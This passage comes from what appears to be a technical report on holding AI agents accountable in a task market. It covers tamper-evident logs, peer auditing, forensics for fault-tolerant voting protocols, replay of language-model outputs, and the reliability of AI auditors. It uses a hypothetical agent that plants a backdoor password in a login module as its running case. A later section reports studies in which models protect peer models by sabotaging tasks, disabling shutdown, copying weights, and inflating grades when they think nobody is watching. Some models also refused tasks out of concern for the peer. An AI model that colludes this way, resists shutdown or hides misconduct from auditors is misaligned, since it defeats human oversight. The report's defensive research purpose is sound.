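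Sharif lets agents with no verified identity, or only a self-issued one, keep their own records, and recommends an independent recorder for the rest. He argues that an independent recorder has no incentive to omit or alter entries. This is reasonable if an outside party runs the recorder, but not if A17's operator does.

To protect privacy, the format stores hashes of inputs and outputs and forbids storing the raw data. A hash is useful only if somebody still has the original. The market could match the hash of A17's output against the buyer's copy of the module, but it could learn almost nothing from the hash of a web page that nobody saved. When privacy law requires deletion, a "tombstone" replaces the record and keeps the original's hash so that the chain can still be verified. The tombstone shows that a record once existed, but not that the stated reason for deleting it was genuine.

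### Current agent software and missing logs

Existing agent software rarely offers this kind of protection. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) found that only two of the earlier approaches it surveyed protected records against undetected changes. It also reports a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects, which produced 617 security findings, 269 of them critical. Of the 617, 64% concerned tools that accept unchecked input from the model. The paper argues that software with such basic flaws is unlikely to keep trustworthy records. This is plausible but was not tested directly, since the scan measured security weaknesses rather than the quality of logs.

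They also prove that if a rule depends on a field that the records leave out, no number of records can settle whether an agent obeyed it. Suppose the market requires a person to approve every delivery, but its log format has no field for approvals. A million intact entries would not show whether A17 had approval.

When logs are missing altogether, the text that agents produced may still allow some attribution. Nian and colleagues describe a method that hides a statistical signal in each agent's text as the model generates it. Someone with the key can later estimate which agent wrote each passage. In tests with four to six agents, the method attributed 82% to 87% of tokens correctly.

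The method did much worse in a harder test that removed all the agents' identifiers, scoring 22% to 24%, while the alternatives scored 0% to 4%. If the method's scores are simple accuracy, they are close to chance, since a random guess among four to six agents would be right 17% to 25% of the time. Someone also has to set up the method before the text exists, which A17's operator would have had no reason to do.

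### Storage and delay

The cryptography requires few resources. Crosby and Wallach collected four million log entries from 13 university servers and replayed them 20 times to simulate a log of 80 million. The entries took up 14.0 GB and the hash tree another 13.6 GB, or about 170 bytes per entry. The tree nearly doubles the storage for short system messages like these, but it would add only about 4% to a 4 KB agent record.

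Their prototype added 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, with 83% of the processing time spent signing the heads. Moving the signing elsewhere raised the rate to 10,500 entries per second. If each of the market's 1,000 agents took 1,000 actions a day, the log would receive about 12 entries per second. Producing proofs can be slower. The prototype produced 8,600 inclusion proofs per second for recent entries held in memory, but only 32 per second for entries scattered across the disk.

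Recording each action before it runs also adds a delay. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds for a component that intercepts a tool call, checks it against a set of rules and writes a signed, hash-chained record. The delay was at most 23.1 milliseconds in 99% of cases, while a language model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (Nguyen and Husain, 2026) reports about 0.17 milliseconds per request for a system that also keeps a signed, chained log, but its simulation ran inside a single process, while the 8.3 milliseconds include communication between two programs. Both figures also include security checks, so they overstate the delay from logging alone.

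Storing the original material takes far more space than storing the hashes. Transcripts from the July attack often ran to many millions of tokens. At roughly four bytes per token, a ten-million-token transcript takes about 40 MB. If the market stored one such transcript per day for each of its 1,000 agents, it would add about 40 GB daily, compared with 170 MB for a Merkle tree over a million new entries.

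## Peer auditing that produces proof of a fault

A tamper-evident log preserves evidence, but someone still has to compare its entries with what the agent should have done. If the market's staff do all the checking, buyers and agents have to trust the market. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) has the participants do the checking instead. Each participant, or node, keeps a hash-chained log of its own messages, and several other nodes act as its witnesses.

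### How a PeerReview audit works

Suppose the market's rules let an agent promise at most 10 hours of work at a time, and A17 promises 8 hours to one buyer and 5 hours to another. This example adapts a toy protocol from the PeerReview paper, in which a server has 10 units of storage to lend. Each promise looks acceptable to its buyer. PeerReview exposes the conflict in five steps.

1. **Both sides log each message.** A17 enters the 8-hour promise in its log and sends it with a signed log head. The buyer's software checks the signature, logs the message and returns an acknowledgment with its own signed head. Each side now has proof that the other logged the exchange.
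2. **Recipients forward the signed heads.** Both buyers send the heads they received to A17's witnesses.
3. **A witness fetches the log.** It asks A17 for every entry between the oldest and newest heads it holds. The entries must form one chain that matches all the heads. If A17 kept a separate log for each buyer, no single chain can match both.
4. **The witness replays the log.** It starts a copy of the reference program, which defines how A17 should behave, and feeds it the inputs from the log. The reference program refuses the second promise, but the log shows that A17 made it.
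5. **The witness shares the proof.** Anyone can check A17's signature and repeat the replay, so nobody has to take the witness's word.

Witnesses also search A17's log for signed heads that other agents sent it, and forward each one to the sender's witnesses. Otherwise A17 could protect a dishonest partner by not reporting the partner's messages.

If A17 doesn't respond, the waiting node sends a challenge to A17's witnesses, who forward it to A17. The challenge has to contain evidence that a correct node could answer it. The evidence can be the unacknowledged message, or two signed heads, which show that A17 must have the log entries between them.

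Each node assigns every other node one of three verdicts. "Trusted" means that it has no proof of a fault by the other node and no unanswered challenge to it. "Suspected" means that the other node has not yet answered a challenge, and an answer clears the suspicion. "Exposed" means that there is proof of a fault, and this verdict is permanent.

### What PeerReview guarantees

In PeerReview, a correct node follows its assigned program and a faulty node departs from it. The completeness guarantee has two parts:

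- If a node never acknowledges a message from a correct node, every correct node eventually suspects it forever.
- If a node sends a message that breaks the protocol, and the message directly or indirectly affects a correct node, then every correct node eventually exposes or forever suspects at least one faulty node that sent the message or sent others that resulted from it.

The accuracy guarantee also has two parts:

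- No correct node suspects another correct node forever.
- No correct node ever exposes another correct node.

"Eventually" sets no deadline, and the second completeness guarantee can hold even if the original culprit escapes. If A17 sends an improper message to a dishonest partner, and the partner hides it while dealing with honest buyers, the evidence may lead only to the partner.

Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who replays a log cannot tell whether its entries about the outside world are true, and cannot find fault with conduct that the rules allow.

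The backdoor is harder to handle than the double promise. A replay could expose it only if the reference program, given the same job, would reliably have written different code. Nobody has such a program for writing login modules, and a language model may write different code each time it runs.

### The assumptions behind the guarantees

PeerReview requires deterministic programs, which always produce the same outputs from the same starting state and inputs. Programmers can often make ordinary software deterministic by logging the time of each event and the starting value of any random-number generator. For one test, Haeberlen and colleagues had to change 467 lines of the Linux kernel because its file system placed data partly at random.

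During testing, PeerReview also exposed several timing bugs in an email program, because the program behaved differently when replayed. This helped the developers, but it means a bug can produce the same kind of proof against an honest operator as cheating would.

Each node also needs a key tied to a unique identity by a certificate or similar arrangement. Messages between correct nodes must eventually arrive if the sender keeps retrying, and the hash function and signatures must be secure. Witnesses need a copy of the reference program and a way to start it from a saved state.

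Finally, PeerReview requires at least one correct node among each node and its witnesses, so a dishonest agent must have at least one honest witness. If it has none, PeerReview may miss its faults, but it still won't produce a false proof against a correct node.

### Three test systems and their costs

Haeberlen and colleagues tested PeerReview on a video-streaming network, a group of file servers and an email service that ran on its users' computers.

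In the streaming test, 100 clients were supposed to forward video to each other, and each had two witnesses. Without PeerReview, a client could receive all the video without forwarding any. With it, a client that refused to forward anything soon stopped receiving video. A client that forwarded only when challenged still received most of the video, but it had to send more data than it would have by cooperating.

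In the email test, three nodes falsely denied holding a stored item. PeerReview exposed each one after its first false reply, even though the user who stored the item and the user who requested it were never online at the same time. In a replay of one day's traffic from 25 users, five witnesses per node raised average traffic from 18.0 to 80.5 kilobits per second. Each log grew by 14.4 MB an hour, or roughly 125 GB a year.

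The four file servers each had two witnesses, so each server replayed the work of two others in addition to its own, and throughput fell to about a third. When requests came in short bursts, postponing the audits restored nearly all the lost throughput. PeerReview also raised the average time for an empty request from 78 microseconds to about 1.6 milliseconds, mostly because of the signatures. The added delay matters on a fast local network but would be negligible for an agent that waits seconds for a language model.

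Replay is likely to be the larger burden on the market. If checking a job takes as much computing as doing it, an agent that audits six others has only a seventh of its capacity left for paid work.

### Why silence cannot be proved

A17 signed both promises, and no correct agent would have sent both, so together they prove a fault. If A17 stops answering, nobody has such proof, and a late reply could still show that the suspicion was groundless.

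Haeberlen and Kuznetsov (2009), in *The Fault Detection Problem*, make this distinction precise. They divide all faults into four classes, according to what the correct nodes could learn by pooling their evidence:

| Class | What the correct nodes could establish | Can they detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Non-observable | Everything they saw fits a run in which every node was correct | No |
| Ambiguous | Some node is faulty, but it may lie outside the group under suspicion | No |
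| Omission | A node in the group failed to send or acknowledge a required message | Yes, but only as a suspicion |
| Commission | A node in the group sent messages that no correct node would send | Yes, with proof |

One of their examples shows how an investigation can narrow down the suspects. Two nodes each send a number from 1 to 10 to a third node, which adds them and reports the total to a fourth. If the fourth receives 23, one of the other three must be faulty, because the total should be at most 20, but the fourth can't tell which from the total alone. If the third node can produce a signed message in which one of the two senders sent 18, the signature identifies that sender as a culprit. If it produces nothing, the third node becomes a suspect, but it might still be waiting for a lost message.

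Detecting omissions also takes more messages than detecting commission faults. If up to *f* nodes may be faulty, the correct nodes may have to send *f* + 2 messages for every message in the original system to detect commission faults, and 3*f* + 4 to detect omissions. With up to 100 dishonest agents, that is 102 messages versus 304. If more than half the nodes may be faulty and all correct nodes must agree on whom to suspect, the number for omissions rises to (*N* − 1)², where *N* is the number of nodes, or 998,001 messages in a market of 1,000 agents. These are worst-case figures, and a system that accepts a small chance of missing a fault can use far fewer messages.

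Haeberlen and Kuznetsov note that if message and processing times have known limits, the other nodes can establish in a finite time that a node has failed to send a required message. The open internet has no such limits. The market could still make it a rule to suspend any agent that doesn't answer within 24 hours, but breaking that rule would not prove that the agent had cheated.

The distinction matters when A17 leaves. If its witnesses have already fetched the relevant part of its log (in the tests, they fetched logs every 10 seconds), they can prove the double promise without its help. If they hold only signed heads, they can show that A17 owes them log entries, but not what those entries contain. The suspicion may lapse, because nodes eventually discard old logs. Haeberlen and colleagues recommend keeping logs for months and letting a human operator revoke the certificates of nodes that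 stay silent for a long time.

### How many witnesses the market needs

Suppose the market assigns witnesses at random and one agent in ten is dishonest. The chance that three particular witnesses are all dishonest is about 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. That looks small for A17 alone, but the market has 1,000 agents. For *w* witnesses per agent, a dishonest share *d* and *N* agents, the chance that at least one agent has no honest witness is approximately

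P = 1 − (1 − d^w)^N

With three witnesses, this gives 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Six witnesses reduce it to about 0.1%.

| Witnesses per agent | Chance that A17 has no honest witness | Chance that any of the 1,000 agents has none | Chance that any of the 100 dishonest agents has none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.1% | 63% | 10% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 10% | 1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1% | 0.1% |
| 6 | 0.0001% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

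The 63% overstates the danger because it includes honest agents whose witnesses all happen to be dishonest. Those agents have no fault to hide, and their witnesses cannot fabricate a proof against them. The last column is a better measure of the risk of missing misbehavior. Even with three witnesses, there is only about a 10% chance that at least one dishonest agent has no honest witness.

The market would need 100 witnesses per agent to rule out the possibility completely, since A17's witnesses could otherwise all come from the other 99 dishonest agents. The traffic needed to share signed heads between groups of witnesses grows with the square of the group's size, so 100 witnesses would generate nearly 280 times as much of it as six. Haeberlen and colleagues estimated that, with 10% of nodes faulty, their email service could support an absolute guarantee for only about 130 nodes on the home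 broadband of the time. The estimate rose to more than 10,000 nodes when they accepted a one-in-a-million chance of an all-faulty witness group and a similar chance of missing any given fault.

The calculation treats every agent as a separate party, so one operator with many fake identities could make the true odds much worse. It also counts a witness as honest only if it performs its audits. An agent that never lies but skips audits to save money is as useless as a dishonest one, so the share of useless witnesses could be well above 10%.

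### Proof from conflicting votes

Proving a fault in some decisions requires no replay. Suppose the market asks a committee of 100 voters whether to pay A17 or refund the buyer. The committee uses a Byzantine fault-tolerant protocol, which keeps honest voters in agreement as long as fewer than a third of the members are faulty. Such a protocol typically has *n* = 3*f* + 1 voters, where *f* is the number of faulty voters it tolerates, and requires a quorum of 2*f* + 1 signatures for a decision.

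For 100 voters, *f* is 33 and a quorum is 67. If one buyer holds a valid decision to pay and another party holds a valid decision to refund, the two carry 134 signatures between them. With only 100 voters, at least 34 must have signed both. In general, the overlap is at least

2(2f + 1) − (3f + 1) = f + 1

An honest voter never signs two conflicting decisions in the same round, so the two documents prove that at least 34 voters broke the rules. This works only if each decision carries its voters' signatures (Freitas de Souza, Kuznetsov and Tucci-Piergiovanni, 2021, *Accountability and Reconfiguration*). The method is narrower than PeerReview because it catches only misconduct that produces conflicting results, but it doesn't require checking everything each voter does.

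A random committee from the market would contain about 10 dishonest agents, far fewer than the 34 needed to produce a conflict. If a conflict did occur, the proof would therefore also suggest that the market had far more dishonest agents than estimated or that someone had packed the committee.

Proof is harder when the conflicting decisions come from different rounds, because voters can sometimes change their votes legitimately. In PBFT, a widely studied protocol, the 67 voters who commit to paying A17 must report that commitment to the leader of any later round. A later leader can propose a refund only if status reports from 67 voters permit the change. If the committee then approves the refund, at least 34 voters must have signed both the earlier commitment and a later report that concealed it. The investigator identifies them by comparing the two sets of signatures.

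### Protocols that hide the culprits

Not every protocol keeps the evidence for this comparison. *BFT Protocol Forensics* (Sheng, Wang and colleagues, 2020) examines what investigators can prove after faulty voters cause conflicting decisions. The table applies its results to 100 voters. Small design details that don't affect a protocol's normal security or speed can determine whether investigators identify 34 culprits or none.

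| Protocol | Culprits that investigators can prove | Honest voters' records they need |
|---|---|---|
| PBFT with signed messages | At least 34 | 1 |
| HotStuff, if each vote gives the round of the earlier certificate it relies on | At least 34 | 1 |
| HotStuff, if each vote gives only a hash of that certificate | At least 34 | Up to 34 |
| HotStuff, if votes give neither | At most 1 | Even all of them are not enough to prove more |
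| PBFT with message authentication codes | 0 | Even all of them are not enough |
| Algorand | 0 | Even all of them are not enough |

Message authentication codes make PBFT faster, but they can't prove to a third party who sent a message. The sender and recipient share the secret key, so the recipient could have forged any message it claims to have received. Sheng and colleagues construct two scenarios that have different culprits but leave investigators with identical records. Any rule that identified the culprits in one scenario would therefore blame innocent voters in the other.

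The HotStuff variants differ only in whether they include a field showing which earlier certificate each vote relied on. Honest voters may follow a conflicting proposal once it has enough support, so investigators must find the first round in which voters improperly abandoned the earlier decision. Without the field, the culprits can withhold the crucial message and leave investigators unable to identify that round.

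In Algorand, a blockchain protocol, faulty voters can cause a conflict by withholding their votes from some honest voters, who then change their position as the rules require. An investigator cannot distinguish this from a case in which the recipients received the votes and lied about it.

Even in the better designs, PBFT and HotStuff, the guarantee holds only while at most 66 of the 100 voters are faulty, because 67 could form a quorum without any honest voter and keep the evidence to themselves. Sheng and colleagues prove that investigators can identify at most one culprit in any protocol that uses a smaller group of 2*f* + 1 voters and relies on messages arriving within a known time.

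Once the market has proof of a fault, it can remove the agents responsible. Freitas de Souza and colleagues describe a system that replaces voters proven faulty and merges the conflicting versions of its records. It assumes that faulty voters are always a minority in the current group and that the system's users may crash but do not lie. The second assumption would be hard to defend in the task market.

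### Lower-cost designs

Many companies use simpler protocols, such as Raft and Paxos, to keep copies of a database consistent. These tolerate crashed servers, but one dishonest server can break them. For example, a dishonest leader can send one entry to half the servers and a different entry to the rest. PeerReview could catch this, but the servers would have to log and sign every message.

*CFT-Forensics* (Tang, Sheng and colleagues, 2024) reduces the overhead by signing only what an investigator needs. The system keeps signed records of which servers elected each leader and which accepted the latest entry. If honest servers end up with conflicting records, an auditor can identify at least one faulty server and prove its fault. Finding more is not guaranteed, since one faulty server is enough to cause the conflict.

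The signatures and hashes add 162 bytes to a typical exchange between a leader and another server, 58% fewer than the 388 bytes PeerReview adds. Tang and colleagues ran PeerReview without its witnesses in this comparison, so the full system would add more. In tests with short messages, their version of Raft reached 87.8% of the original's peak throughput and took 46% longer (44 milliseconds) to confirm each entry. In a prototype digital currency, throughput fell by only 2.2%.

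CFT-Forensics relies on a central auditor that can request every server's records. That would suit the market's own servers, where the staff could act as auditor. It would be less useful for checking A17's work, because A17 isn't copying an agreed list of entries.

*TNIC* (Giantsidi, Pritzi and colleagues, 2025) uses a special network card to prevent equivocation instead of detecting it afterwards. The card gives every outgoing message a number that only increases and a code that covers both the message and the number. A compromised computer cannot make the card issue two different messages with the same number. With this card, PeerReview's witnesses no longer need to exchange signed heads to find forked logs, but they still have to replay each log to find other faults.

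The card also allows smaller voting groups. For example, a group needs 67 members instead of 100 to tolerate 33 faulty voters. Giantsidi and colleagues report up to six times the throughput of similar systems that rely on secure areas inside ordinary processors.

In return, everyone has to trust the card's manufacturer, its supply chain and the company that supplies its internal design. The market would also have to persuade A17's operator to install a card. If an attacker defeated the cards, the smaller group would leave less evidence, because two groups of 34 among 67 voters may share only one member, while two quorums of 67 among 100 voters share at least 34.

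## Auditing language-model agents

PeerReview's replay fails for A17's backdoor in two ways. A language model's output can vary between runs, so a mismatch does not prove that anyone cheated. Even a perfect match would not show whether the code was misconduct, because there is no reference program for login modules.

### Why the same model gives different outputs

A language model writes one token at a time. At each step it scores every possible next token, and a sampling program picks one partly at random, favoring those with high scores. Logging the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, makes the random choices repeatable.

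The scores can also change between runs. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. A vendor's hardware may change the order of addition depending on how many other requests it is processing. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference can change which one scores highest, and all the later tokens may then differ too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites a test that ran one prompt 1,000 times, always taking the top-scoring token, and got 80 different outputs.

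Engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware with "batch-invariant" software, which gives the same result whatever else the machine is processing. *LLM-42* (2026) proposes enforcing determinism only for requests that need it, such as audits. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) reports that a model on a local machine, handling one request at a time with a fixed seed, replays exactly. Du and Chen run replays one at a time on an otherwise idle server, because simultaneous requests can disturb the arithmetic even in batch-invariant modes.

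### Logging enough for a replay

A17's work could therefore be replayed exactly if its operator had run an open-weight model under these conditions and logged everything that went into it. *HANSARD* (Sardianos, Pla et al., 2026) calls this record a "determinism capsule", which holds the seed, the sampling settings, hashes of the model version and every tool response. The tool responses matter because a web page that A17 read may have changed since. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) points out that even a full set of saved responses can fall short, because the replayed agent may send a query that the original never sent.

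Such a record is harder to obtain for a hosted model. The vendor can change the model behind a name, so *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) logs both the name the researcher requested and the name the vendor reported. Neither name identifies the model as reliably as a hash would, but only the vendor can compute a hash if the weights are secret. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (2026) saves its prompts, settings and raw responses, but does not claim exact reproduction because the vendors' sampling seeds were unavailable.

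Logging a bare seed creates two problems. If A17 uses the same generator to create passwords for the shop, anyone who learns the seed can compute the passwords. If A17's operator chooses the seed, it can try thousands until the model writes a backdoor, then log only that run and blame chance. *CSAR* (Backes, Druschel and colleagues, 2009) solves both problems for ordinary software. The participants choose the starting number jointly, so no single party controls it. The agent then produces each new number with its private key, and auditors check the sequence backwards with the public key.

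The toy RSA key from the start of this report (public numbers 33 and 3, private key 7) shows how. Starting from 4, A17 repeatedly raises the latest number to the power 7 and keeps the remainder after division by 33, which gives 16, then 25, then 31. An auditor who has seen 25 can cube it and keep the remainder to get back to 16, then do the same to 16 to get back to 4. Without the private key, the auditor cannot work out that 31 comes next. CSAR hashes these numbers before using them as random values. With a 1,024-bit key, generating a value took less than 20 microseconds and checking one took less than 10. A dishonest agent can still compute its own future values in advance, but it cannot change them without failing the check.

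CSAR makes the random choices accountable but does not address rounding differences, so auditors of a hosted model also need to decide how much variation to accept.

### Checking outputs within a tolerance

In Karvonen and colleagues' method, the auditor reruns the model with the same seed and measures how far each logged token's score falls below the score of the token the auditor would have chosen. Suppose the model gives "return" a score of 5.00 and "if" a score of 4.60, and the noise generated from the seed adds 0.20 to "return" and 0.90 to "if". The sampler picks "if", by 5.50 to 5.20. Rounding on the auditor's machine changes the model's scores to 5.01 and 4.59, but "if" still wins, by 5.49 to 5.21. If the log gives "return" as the chosen token, the gap is 0.28. A single gap of that size is weak evidence, so the auditor averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with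 honest runs.

The tests covered three open-weight models, with about a million tokens per configuration. Over 98% of tokens matched exactly between honest machines. Within 300 tokens, the method distinguished a full-precision model from a cheaper version that stored its numbers in 4 bits, with an AUC above 0.999 (1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance) when false alarms were limited to 1% of honest batches. Subtler changes took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. For one model, the method could not distinguish the smallest changes from the differences between two types of graphics chip unless the auditor used the same hardware as the provider.

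The method adds no work for the provider, and the auditor needs only one pass over each text, which is faster than generating it. By comparison, Karvonen and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that a full cryptographic proof for a 2,000-token answer would take weeks. But the auditor needs the model's weights, so outsiders cannot check a closed model this way.

*IMMACULATE* (Guo, Qu and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to audit closed models without seeing their weights. The vendor publishes a hash of its full-precision model, and with each answer it sends a hash that commits it to the scores it used. An auditor poses as an ordinary customer, reveals itself after receiving an answer, and demands proof of how far those scores were from the full-precision model's.

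In tests with four open-weight models, the method caught 42% to 99% of individual requests in which the vendor had substituted a smaller model, but only 1.3% to 10.3% of those answered with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers. None of the thousands of honest requests in the tests triggered a false alarm. Guo and colleagues estimate that the true false-alarm rate is under one in 100,000, but they extrapolated that figure statistically from the rarest values they saw.

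An auditor can catch a vendor that cheats often even if each check is unlikely to expose it. Guo and colleagues consider an auditor who checks 3,000 requests a day and raises the alarm at four failures. If the vendor cheats on 10% of requests and each audited request has at least a 0.1% chance of exposing it, the auditor has at least a 30% chance of catching it each day, and the vendor is very unlikely to escape detection for a month. The logging slowed the vendor's service by at most 1%. Each proof took 400 to 900 times as long to produce as the original answer. The prototype generated proofs in a secure area of a processor, so the auditor also had to trust that hardware.

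Both methods were designed mainly to catch vendors that cut corners or misconfigure their systems. In A17's case, it is more useful to find out whether the model wrote the second password or the operator added it by hand. Karvonen and colleagues' seed-based check could help, because a hand-written passage would contain tokens that the model would probably not have picked. An average over a long module could hide a few such tokens, so the investigator should look for rare, large gaps. Methods that compare only the model's internal state would not help because, as Karvonen and colleagues explain, someone can write any text, run it through the correct model and record a perfect match.

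### When a replay matches but the rule is missing

If the replay is exact and A17's model writes the second password again, that confirms where the code came from. The logged inputs may also show why the model wrote it, for example because of a malicious web page or an operator's instruction to hide a password. But if they contain only the buyer's specification, the password could be a sabotage attempt, a maintenance feature or a leftover from testing. *AGNT2* (2026), a design for a payment network for agents, acknowledges that an auditor cannot prove a language model's output wrong by re-execution alone. It relies on reputation and financial penalties to discourage fraud, and leaves a procedure for judging output quality to future work.

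Some of the market's rules can be checked by a program that anyone can rerun. Others require somebody to interpret what A17 did.

| A program can check | Someone has to judge |
|---|---|
| A17 spent at most $50 on tools | The purchases were useful for the job |
| A17 contacted only approved addresses | Its messages to those addresses disclosed nothing confidential |
| A person approved the delivery in advance | A17's summary gave that person a fair picture of the code |
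| The module passes the buyer's tests | The second password is a backdoor |

The market can turn some judgments into rules. For example, it could ban any login method not in the specification and use a scanner to search deliveries for fixed passwords. The scanner would miss a subtle flaw in the password check that had the same effect, and it might flag a harmless test account. Du and Chen's auditing system similarly finds an agent culpable only if it breached a duty registered in advance. The market would still have to anticipate the misconduct and describe it precisely enough to check.

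A witness can offer only an opinion on the remaining judgments. PeerReview's protection against false exposure depends on proofs that anyone can repeat, so it does not cover these opinions. An auditor who misreads the code can therefore condemn an honest agent.

### AI auditors and long records

People cannot read everything 1,000 agents write, so AI systems would probably make most of these judgments in the market. Their reliability depends heavily on the task. In the Who&When benchmark, which Du and Chen cite, AI judges read the logs of failed multi-agent tasks and tried to identify the agent and the step responsible. The best method named the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time.

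The benchmark dates from 2025, and current models may do better. But its logs contain ordinary failures, and an agent trying to hide its misconduct should be harder to catch. In the July 2026 investigation, AI analysts usually identified who had posted a message but sometimes misjudged whether the conduct was deceptive.

Auditors do much better on short, self-contained work. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate code patches and used tests to determine which ones worked. When a patch was presented in a new conversation, the ratings separated working patches from faulty ones almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.99. There is no similarly clear standard for judging subtle misconduct in a long record.

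### Leniency toward a model's own work

Models can be less accurate when they review something they have just done. Khullar and colleagues tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks and compared ratings of the same action at different positions in a conversation. When the model rated its patch in the same response that produced it, the AUC fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The model mostly overrated its bad patches. In one setting, models were five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a malicious hidden instruction. Letting the models reason more did not consistently help.

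In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk when it saw the action in a new conversation, but 0 when the action appeared as its own. Shifts toward harsher ratings were five to ten times less common.

The bias appeared only when the model saw the code as part of its own side of the conversation, and it was strongest when the model had just written the code. Telling the model that it had written the code was not enough. The market should therefore not ask A17 to audit itself, but a separate copy of the same model that receives the module in a new conversation would avoid most of this bias.

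A copy may still have other biases. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier studies in which models favored their own writing, or that of related models, when choosing between alternatives. One explanation is that models favor text they find predictable, which includes their own. This bias could matter if the market used an AI judge to compare A17's module with a competitor's.

### Models that shield other models

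Some models go further and act to protect another AI system. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* reports experiments in which eight models received ordinary tasks and information about their past dealings with another model, the peer. Nobody told them to protect the peer, but all eight sometimes did, for instance by deliberately introducing errors, disabling a shutdown process or copying the peer's weights to another machine. The rate of such behavior reached 99% in some conditions and was higher when the peer had been cooperative.

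In one task that resembled an audit, a "critic" had to grade a peer. According to Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026), some critics pretended to grade accurately when they thought people were watching and altered the scores when they thought they were unobserved. *Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication, again found that the peer's quality affected how models treated it. It also reports that some models, especially Claude Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, sometimes openly refused a task because they considered it unethical to shut down the peer. Market participants can at least see from an open refusal that they need another auditor, but they could mistake an inflated score for a clean result.

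These were constructed scenarios in which the peer's survival was at stake, and the models are older than the best ones now available. The experiments show that models can shield each other, but not how often they would do so in ordinary code reviews. They do suggest hiding from an auditor which agent wrote a module and that a bad verdict will lead to exclusion, since an auditor that lacks either fact has less reason to protect the author. The market also should not depend on agents to volunteer reports, since those in the July attack almost never considered alerting a person.

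### Ten auditors running one model

Using more auditors helps only if they make different mistakes. If ten AI auditors each missed 10% of backdoors and erred independently, all ten would miss the same backdoor once in ten billion cases.

Now suppose all ten run the same model, and 8% of backdoors are of a kind that this model never recognizes. Each copy misses about 2.2% of the other backdoors at random, so its overall miss rate is still 10%. The chance that all ten miss a backdoor is

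0.08 + 0.92 × 0.022¹⁰ ≈ 0.08

The nine extra auditors reduce the miss rate only from 10% to 8%, and more copies would hardly reduce it further. The same problem undermines the earlier calculation for PeerReview's witnesses, because six honest witnesses that share this blind spot would still miss A17's backdoor 8% of the time.

Researchers summarize this loss with an effective number of auditors. For *n* auditors whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, it is

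n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The ten auditors count as ten if their correlation, ρ, is 0, and as one if it is 1. In the example, ρ is about 0.78, so they count as about 1.2. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) applied the formula to AI judges choosing the better of two answers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested judges on whether one sentence follows from another, using the majority verdict of 100 people as the correct answer.

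| Panel | Average error correlation | Effective number of judges |
|---|---|---|
| Ten judges: five small open-weight models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Nine judges from seven model families (Kohli) | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Three judges: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Ten copies of one model in the backdoor example | 0.78 | 1.2 |

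Auditors from different vendors are not necessarily independent. The three leading models were right 91% to 93% of the time, but they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 5.1% of the items, compared with an expected rate of less than one item in 1,000 if their errors had been independent. Even unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time, and the best single judge did about as well as the panel or better.

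Hossain and colleagues got more independent evidence by mixing strong and weak models. Adding five open-weight judges to six leading ones raised the effective number, which measures how much evidence the votes contain, from 1.9 to 3.8. This number does not predict how often the majority will be right. On one dataset, the mixed panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three leading models alone. On a harder dataset, the mixed panel did better, at 71.3% compared with 68.0%.

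Neither study tested audits of agents' logs, so the market would have to measure the correlation on its own cases. It could plant known backdoors in test modules and record which ones each auditor misses.

### Telling blind spots from collusion

An auditor may give a clean report despite a backdoor either because it has a blind spot and would miss the backdoor no matter who wrote it, or because it is colluding and hides a backdoor it recognizes. Khullar and colleagues draw a similar distinction. They think the leniency they measured is unlikely to have the same cause as deliberate collusion, although it can also let harmful actions through.

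The market can test for collusion by submitting the same module with a planted backdoor several times, varying whether it carries A17's name or a stranger's and whether the auditor appears to be observed. If the auditor misses the backdoor every time, a blind spot is more likely than collusion, and a different model or an ordinary code scanner might find the backdoor. If the auditor misses it only when it knows the author or thinks nobody is watching, the market has evidence of favoritism. The test could still fail if the auditor recognized it as a test.

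The market can also require auditors to support an accusation with evidence that others can check. An auditor that finds A17's backdoor can report the line of code and the second password. The staff can then enter the password on a test copy of the shop and see whether it opens a customer's account. If it does, that would prove the backdoor exists, even if every auditor runs the same model. But a clean report from those auditors would not prove that the module is safe.

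## Causal responsibility when several agents contribute

When several agents contribute to one outcome, it may be hard to decide which of them caused the harm, even if the market's logs are intact, the owner of the key that signed each message is known, and the auditors agree on what each agent did.

### When the but-for test fails

Lawyers usually start with the but-for test, under which an action caused a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Suppose the market pays for a delivery as soon as either of two reviewing agents orders it to. Both reviewers skip the required security scan, and both order payment for A17's module. If either reviewer had not ordered payment, the other's order would still have released the money. Neither order is a but-for cause, so under this test neither reviewer is responsible for a payment that their orders plainly brought about.

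Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of actual causation lets the investigator change other facts before applying the test. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, give three conditions for an action to be a cause of an outcome:

- The action and the outcome both happened.
- Under some change to other facts, the outcome depends on the action. As long as the action stands, the change must not prevent the outcome, even if the investigator restores any of the steps between action and outcome to what they actually were.
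- The cause includes nothing superfluous.

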